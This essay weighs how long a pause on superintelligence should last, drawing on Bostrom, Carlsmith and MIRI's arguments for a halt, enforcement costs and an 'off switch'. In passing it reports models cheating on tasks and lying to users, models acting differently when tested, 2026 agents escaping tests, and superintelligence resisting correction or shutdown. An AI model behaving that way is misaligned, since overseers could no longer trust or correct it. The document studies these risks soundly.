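Bostrom's model also uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith thinks is much too high, because about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. He gets 2.5% by assuming that a person with 40 years left is as likely to die next year as in any later year they reach, but most such people will die towards the end of that period. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If research cuts AI risk by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in his formula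 lowers the risk at which waiting should end from 19% to 6%. Over several decades, the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the right figure for a long delay is somewhere between the two.

### When another year is no longer worth it

Carlsmith judges how long a delay should last using two yearly rates, the 0.75% of people who die and his figure of 0.1% for threats to civilisation other than AI. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk by between 0.1 and one percentage point. The lower figure is for people who care mainly about civilisation's long-term future, and the higher one is for those who care mainly about people alive today. He thinks safety research could easily achieve such cuts for several years, though maybe not for decades.

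A simplified model turns this into a stopping rule. Suppose the AI risk is now *q*, and research during a pause reduces it at a rate of *k* a year. Other dangers do their damage at a rate of *b* a year, and safe superintelligence would end them. One more year of pause then lowers the AI risk by about *k* × *q*. It also costs about *b* × (1 − *q*), because the other dangers matter only in the cases where AI would have gone well. The pause should continue while the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal:

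*k* × *q* = *b* × (1 − *q*), which gives *q* = *b* / (*k* + *b*)

Bostrom's formula has the same form if nobody dies of ordinary causes after superintelligence arrives. The best stopping point is above zero whenever *b* is. If *k* is 10%, a pause should end when the AI risk reaches about 1% for someone who uses Carlsmith's 0.1%, and about 7% for someone who uses his 0.75%. Starting from a risk of 20%, reaching those levels takes 30 years and a little over ten years, respectively. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by about 20 years on how long a pause should last, because one gives more weight to future generations.

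The rule assumes that nothing goes wrong with AI during the pause. An imperfect pause should end sooner. Suppose a pause has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, so that it has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 55% chance of lasting 30. Suppose also that a collapse starts a race with a 25% risk of catastrophe, however much researchers have learned by then. That adds 0.5 percentage points of risk a year, five times Carlsmith's lower figure for other dangers. Someone who uses that figure should then end the pause when the AI risk has fallen to about 5%, after 14 years instead of 30.

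The model is crude. AI risk probably won't fall by a constant fraction each year, and Carlsmith notes that other dangers could grow during a pause if existing AI helps people make biological weapons. He also expects some serious dangers to remain for years after a safe superintelligence arrives, so waiting would do less harm than the rule implies.

### How safe is safe enough?

The stopping rule can help assess exit standards. The table assumes that AI risk starts at 20%, that research reduces it at a rate of 10% a year, and that the pause never fails. It shows the results of ending the pause at different levels of risk. The middle column gives the chance that AI, or another danger with an annual risk of 0.1%, destroys civilisation. The last column gives the chance that a person alive today dies in an AI catastrophe or, at a death rate of 0.75% a year, dies before safe superintelligence arrives.

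| AI risk when the pause ends | Length of pause | Total risk to civilisation | Total risk to a person now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | 20% |
| 7% | 10 years | 8% | 14% |
| 1% | 30 years | 3.9% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 53 years | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 76 years | 7.3% | 43% |

In this model, raising the safety standard from 99% to 99.9% increases the total risk to civilisation from 3.9% to 5.3%. The stricter standard lengthens the pause by 23 years, which removes less than one percentage point of AI risk but adds more than two points of other risks. Someone who insists on the longer pause because a 1% AI risk is still too high is showing zero-risk bias. If the standard were proof that nothing can go wrong, the pause would never end, because the AI risk in this model never reaches zero.

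The middle column also shows that an overly strict standard is much safer for civilisation than no pause. Even the 76-year wait leaves it with about a third of the risk it faces without a pause. If nobody knows the ideal stopping point, it is safer to be too strict than too lax, because ending at 7% adds about four points to the lowest total, while ending at 0.1% adds less than one and a half. For a person who cares only about people alive today, it is safer to be too lax. On that person's figures, even a 1% standard is slightly worse than no pause, and a 99.9% standard is much worse.

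Another defence of strict standards is that nobody can measure AI risk this precisely. Bostrom models a series of safety tests that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would pass 80% of the time. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Developers who want to resume also have an incentive to underestimate the risk. If their estimates tend to be five times too low, a regulator who wants a true risk of 1% should demand an estimate of 0.2%. These problems are a sound reason to add a margin for error to the stopping rule, but advocates who rely on them should be able to say roughly how large the margin is.

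Scher and colleagues propose halting the development of superintelligence "until it can be done safely", and call a halt the only acceptable way to deal with the risk that AI takes over. They leave open how much risk would count as safe. Their standard for ending the halt relies on experts' agreement, so the remaining risk could be a few per cent or almost none, depending on how cautious the experts were. Because "safely" is vague, people who would end a pause at very different levels of risk can support the same proposal. This helps a coalition to form but may split it when members have to decide whether to end the pause.

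A pause can also have an end date. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project believes people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview, describes the delay as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Ordinary AI would keep advancing, enough that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If some of that progress went into medicine, fewer people would die because of the delay than because of a complete halt.

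A fixed end date is easy to check and hard to extend quietly, but it doesn't depend on how safe AI has become. In the simplified model, a ten-year pause would reduce a 20% risk to 16% if *k* were 2%, to about 7% if it were 10%, and to 1% if it were 30%. Governments that chose 2040 in advance wouldn't know how much risk would remain by then.

Bostrom's model with tests suggests a standard that responds to evidence. Under it, developers go ahead soon if a system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed date doesn't allow. Carlsmith wants something similar, with a new decision at each level of capability instead of one pause that ends for good. The standard could then become looser if secret projects were catching up, because waiting would have become more dangerous.

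Even a sensible standard might not bring a pause to an end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. When the agreed moment came, the danger of going ahead would be immediate and the benefits years away, so they might keep deciding to wait a little longer. If the people deciding were always in good health, none of them would have a pressing personal reason to stop waiting. Competition normally limits this kind of delay, so the delay is most likely under a worldwide pause that everyone obeys.

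## Is a pause the only option that does not depend on solving AI safety?

The calculations above assume that research gradually makes AI safer, so a pause of the right length could end at an acceptable level of risk. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI doubt that anyone will learn to control a superintelligence before companies can build one. If they are right, every plan to build one soon will probably end in catastrophe, and a halt is the only policy that can work without a breakthrough in safety.

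### From uncontrollable systems to a halt

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues from how AI is made. Engineers don't write a model's goals in code, it explains, but run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves as they want in training. Nobody can yet read the model's goals from those numbers, so it can pass an ethics test without sharing its developers' values. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier things than giving a model their values. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite efforts to stop them.

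Wrong goals become more dangerous as a system gets better at pursuing them. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and changes its plan whenever an opponent gets in the way. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would treat attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles to get around.

Nobody can tell in advance which system will be the first dangerous one, and testing may not solve this. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* suggests that leading models probably know when people are testing them, and that a model has little reason to attempt an escape unless it expects to succeed. If so, good behaviour from a weak model is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. MIRI concludes that developers would have to solve many problems on "the first critical try". Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they might not survive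 the escape of a superintelligence.

These problems would undermine most other plans too. A licensing office needs a test for whether a system is safe, and a careful company that wins the race still has to control what it builds. A plan to have AI do safety research needs AI that researchers can trust. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if they all rely on the same method of detecting deception, and that method has a 10% chance of not working, all three fail together one time in ten.

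If all these steps are right, the only way to avoid the danger is not to build superintelligence, and it wouldn't much matter which company was ahead. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's management is worse than most and some of Anthropic's employees are better, but he wants the law to treat every company alike, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

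A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says they leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system appears. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on the last question. Agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, so developers can't reliably control even current models. But the companies also found and repaired flaws, which means they are getting at least some warnings. The two sides disagree about whether those lessons will still apply to a system smarter than its testers.

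The weakest step in the argument is the inference that partial measures fail because no method is reliable. A method with an even chance of working could halve the risk, and rejecting it because it might fail would be much like zero-risk bias. MIRI avoids that mistake if it has good reason to think current methods would almost certainly fail. But its reasons are mostly theoretical, since nobody has a superintelligence to test those methods on.

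### Why MIRI ranks a halt first

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a halt with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In their preferred scenario, governments build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and later use it to impose a halt. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. In the light-touch scenario, much as today, private companies develop AI and governments mostly leave them alone. In the sabotage scenario, rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to damage each other's projects.

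Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

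They reject the national project because too much has to go right. The United States would have to stay ahead, keep terrorists from getting the technology, avoid war, overcome technical limits, control the AI, turn it into a decisive advantage and prevent its own leaders from abusing that advantage. Even with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of these seven challenges, its chance of meeting all of them would be less than 50%.

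They don't think the light-touch scenario can last, because governments will step in once AI affects national security. Sabotage works only if rivals can see and reach each other's projects. Security would therefore have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments in, and a technical change could upset that balance.

But a halt works only if governments agree to it, find the chips, restrain research and keep the agreement going through changes of leadership. The ratings apply to a world in which governments have done all this, so a reader who looked only at the row of low ratings would be making Carla's error. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, and name political and technical feasibility as their most important assumptions.

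They also call the halt "not a complete strategy", because they want it to end once people have good reason to believe development won't cause a catastrophe. A temporary pause therefore postpones the need to solve AI safety, and only a permanent ban removes it. Successful sabotage could also hold off superintelligence without any progress on safety, so a halt by agreement isn't strictly the only such option.

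Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a pause to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains. Scientists would have to develop the enhancements and then create the enhanced people, who would still have to do the research. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that imperfect enforcement would make it impossible anyway.

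### When the last bit of risk is worth more

Another argument for reducing risk to zero is that annual risks accumulate. If civilisation faces a 1% chance of destruction each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives the results for lower risks.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
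| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| Zero | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of surviving a century by 24 percentage points. An equal cut, from 0.5% to zero, raises it by 39 points, because a safe year is worth more if civilisation is likely to survive all the other years too. Over ten years, each cut adds just under five points. Someone who cares about survival over a century can therefore reasonably value the second cut more.

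This supports a pause only if the pause permanently lowers the yearly risk. Suppose a ten-year pause cuts a 1% yearly risk to zero, and the risk then returns to 1% for the rest of the century. The chance of surviving the century rises only from 37% to 40%. If researchers use those ten years to reduce the yearly risk permanently to 0.1%, the chance of survival rises to 91%.

A permanent ban has to work every year as well. If each year brings a 0.5% chance that a secret project causes a catastrophe, civilisation has a 61% chance of surviving a century under the ban. Building superintelligence might instead be a one-time risk, if a safe superintelligence could then prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. If that one-time risk is 20%, the ban's cumulative risk would exceed it after about 45 years. At MIRI's figure of 90%, that would take about 460 years. So the recurring-risk argument can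 count for or against a permanent ban, depending on how dangerous superintelligence is and whether research makes it safer in the meantime.

### Robust against what?

A pause can prevent a catastrophe even if safety turns out to be very hard, so supporters could call it "robust". But it depends on rival governments cooperating for years. The table shows what happens if either a pause or technical safety work is the only plan. "Easy" means that researchers can make superintelligence safe in the time they would have without a pause.

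| | International cooperation holds | International cooperation fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety is easy** | Both work, but a pause delays the benefits of AI | A pause fails; safety work succeeds if developers use it |
| **Safety is hard** | A pause works while it lasts; safety work fails | Both probably fail |

A pause can work even if AI safety problems are hard to solve, but it depends on political support. Safety work depends less on politics, though a careless company could ignore the results unless a law required it to use them.

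Suppose cooperation has a 20% chance of holding, safety has a 50% chance of being easy, and the two are independent. A pause alone then succeeds 20% of the time and safety work alone 50%, while doing both succeeds 60% of the time. If safety has only a 5% chance of being easy, those chances become 20%, 5% and 24%. The pause is then a much better single plan than safety work, even though its chance of success hasn't changed.

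The two chances may not be independent. If safety is hard, frightening accidents might persuade governments to cooperate on a pause when it is most needed. But MIRI expects no reliable warning signs from the most dangerous systems, so governments might see nothing alarming until it is too late.

Those who think cooperation can hold point to past achievements. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. The example shows that countries can make enormous efforts when they feel threatened. But the Allies were fighting a common enemy, while a pause would require the United States and China to work together despite distrusting each other.

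The table also leaves out intermediate cases. For example, cooperation might last five years before collapsing, and safety research might take eight years when developers would otherwise allow only four. A pause alone would fail when cooperation collapsed, and safety work alone would run out of time, but doing both would give researchers nine years. Carlsmith expects restraint to be most achievable over a few years, and a pause of that length helps when combined with safety work.

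### Do a pause and safety work compete?

Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would abandon technical safety work and put nearly all their effort into an international ban. He sees realistic cases, with and without a long pause, in which the outcome depends on safety research. He especially wants people to learn how to make AI systems that can safely do alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow.

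People who would focus on a halt are more pessimistic about what research can achieve. In the example where safety has a 5% chance of being easy, adding safety work to a pause raises the chance of success by only four percentage points. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 post that says Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". He accepts that if people can survive only with a ban lasting decades, it makes sense to work mainly on getting one, but he doesn't think anyone should be that sure such a ban is necessary.

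Safety policies can also weaken the political case for a halt. Leahy and Gabe, who campaign to stop the development of human-level AI, complain that many people tell them a stop would be best but publicly support only what seems feasible. AI companies can then cite those people as evidence that there is an acceptable way to continue. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its own version, which somewhat supports their suspicion. But one of their readers objected that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest, since someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass.

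According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, supporters of gradual measures and MIRI each think their own message is more persuasive. Supporters of gradual measures believe moderation keeps them on good terms with governments and companies, while MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious language. Polls don't settle this, since a majority preferred safety standards to a ban, and a similar majority supported the Sanders–Casar bill, which contains a ban.

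Pause advocacy and safety research compete for donations and politicians' attention, but less for people, because a good machine-learning researcher may be a poor lobbyist. Supporters of a temporary pause also need safety research to continue so that the extra time is useful.

### The price of a tight ban

A ban on very large training runs could leave most people unaffected, but a ban that nobody could evade would have to cover much more, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips as training methods improved. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident no secret project exists anywhere would require surveillance much scarier than monitoring chips.

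Enforcement could also concentrate power. A national regulator can approve products without making them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. But Carlsmith worries that, without a neutral body that rival powers trust, the governments that decide who may continue developing AI could also end up controlling the most powerful systems. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, a council initially made up of the United States and China would make that decision.

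Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the current course is worse because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good argument if people can control a superintelligence. If MIRI is right that they almost certainly can't, a race is much more likely to end in extinction than in dictatorship, and the danger of dictatorship comes mainly from the ban.

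Careful design could reduce the danger. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which the powers expire unless governments renew them. A sunset clause would make it harder for anyone to keep the powers forever, but it would also set a date on which the pause might suddenly end. Chips and methods left unused during the pause could then allow a jump in AI capabilities.

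Any ban ultimately rests on force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that people who refuse to pay taxes are fined, those who refuse to pay the fine are jailed, and those who try to escape are shot. A national ban on superintelligence would rest on a similar threat. Countries can't be jailed, so the last resort against one is an attack. Carlsmith thinks countries may have to back an agreement with the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes in case a member throws out the inspectors. Countries might even agree to build data centres where the others could easily destroy them.

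That could discourage cheating, but a strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war, and the risk would last as long as enforcement did. If enforcement carried a 0.1% annual chance of a war that destroyed civilisation, the total risk would be nearly 10% over a century. Barnett and Scher's low rating for war seems reasonable for a halt that the major powers build together, but much less so for one that some of them impose on the rest.

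Suppose stricter enforcement would cut the remaining AI risk from 2% to zero but add three percentage points to the risk of war or permanent dictatorship. Choosing stricter enforcement because it eliminates the AI risk would be zero-risk bias in its original sense.

### Building the ability to pause first

Governments could prepare for a halt without deciding to have one. Barnett and Scher mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt", and they hope that people who disagree about the danger can support this, as some do. The philosopher William MacAskill has criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he says the option to slow down later would be "extremely valuable". Carlsmith also supports "building the brakes", so that people can use them if evidence of danger grows stronger.

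Barnett and Scher's off switch would have several levels, so that a government could deal with one dangerous system without stopping everything. The simplest version might cover only the United States. Even that would take work, since they list as an open question whether a president could halt AI development tomorrow, and with what legal powers. Preparations would include emergency plans, joint exercises and more than one way to shut down a data centre. Internationally, Scher and colleagues would start with measures to build trust and make AI projects more transparent, then add restrictions as political support grows.

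This approach postpones many of the drawbacks of a halt until there is a stronger reason to accept them. It also reduces the need to agree now on how hard safety is. But it depends on somebody pressing the switch in time, and advocates of an immediate halt argue that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that pressing it too late would be fatal and that false alarms could be harmful. Waiting is easier to justify for someone who expects useful warnings than for someone convinced that none will come, who should want to stop early.

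Governments could agree in advance on what would trigger a halt. One of Barnett and Scher's examples of a model too dangerous to let spread is an AI that makes AI research five times as fast. A government could use a similar threshold to trigger a halt but set it lower, say at a doubling of research speed, to allow for measurement errors. That would cause more false alarms but leave more time to act.

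An off switch brings some of the dangers of a ban even before anyone uses it. Its owners could threaten to use it against a rival, and Barnett and Scher ask how to stop a misaligned AI from using it to shut down other systems. It could also become unworkable before governments decide they need it, because they can't switch off every downloaded copy of a model. Barnett and Scher leave open how far AI capabilities could spread before the switch became unworkable, so a government that wants the option to pause can't be sure how long it has to build one.
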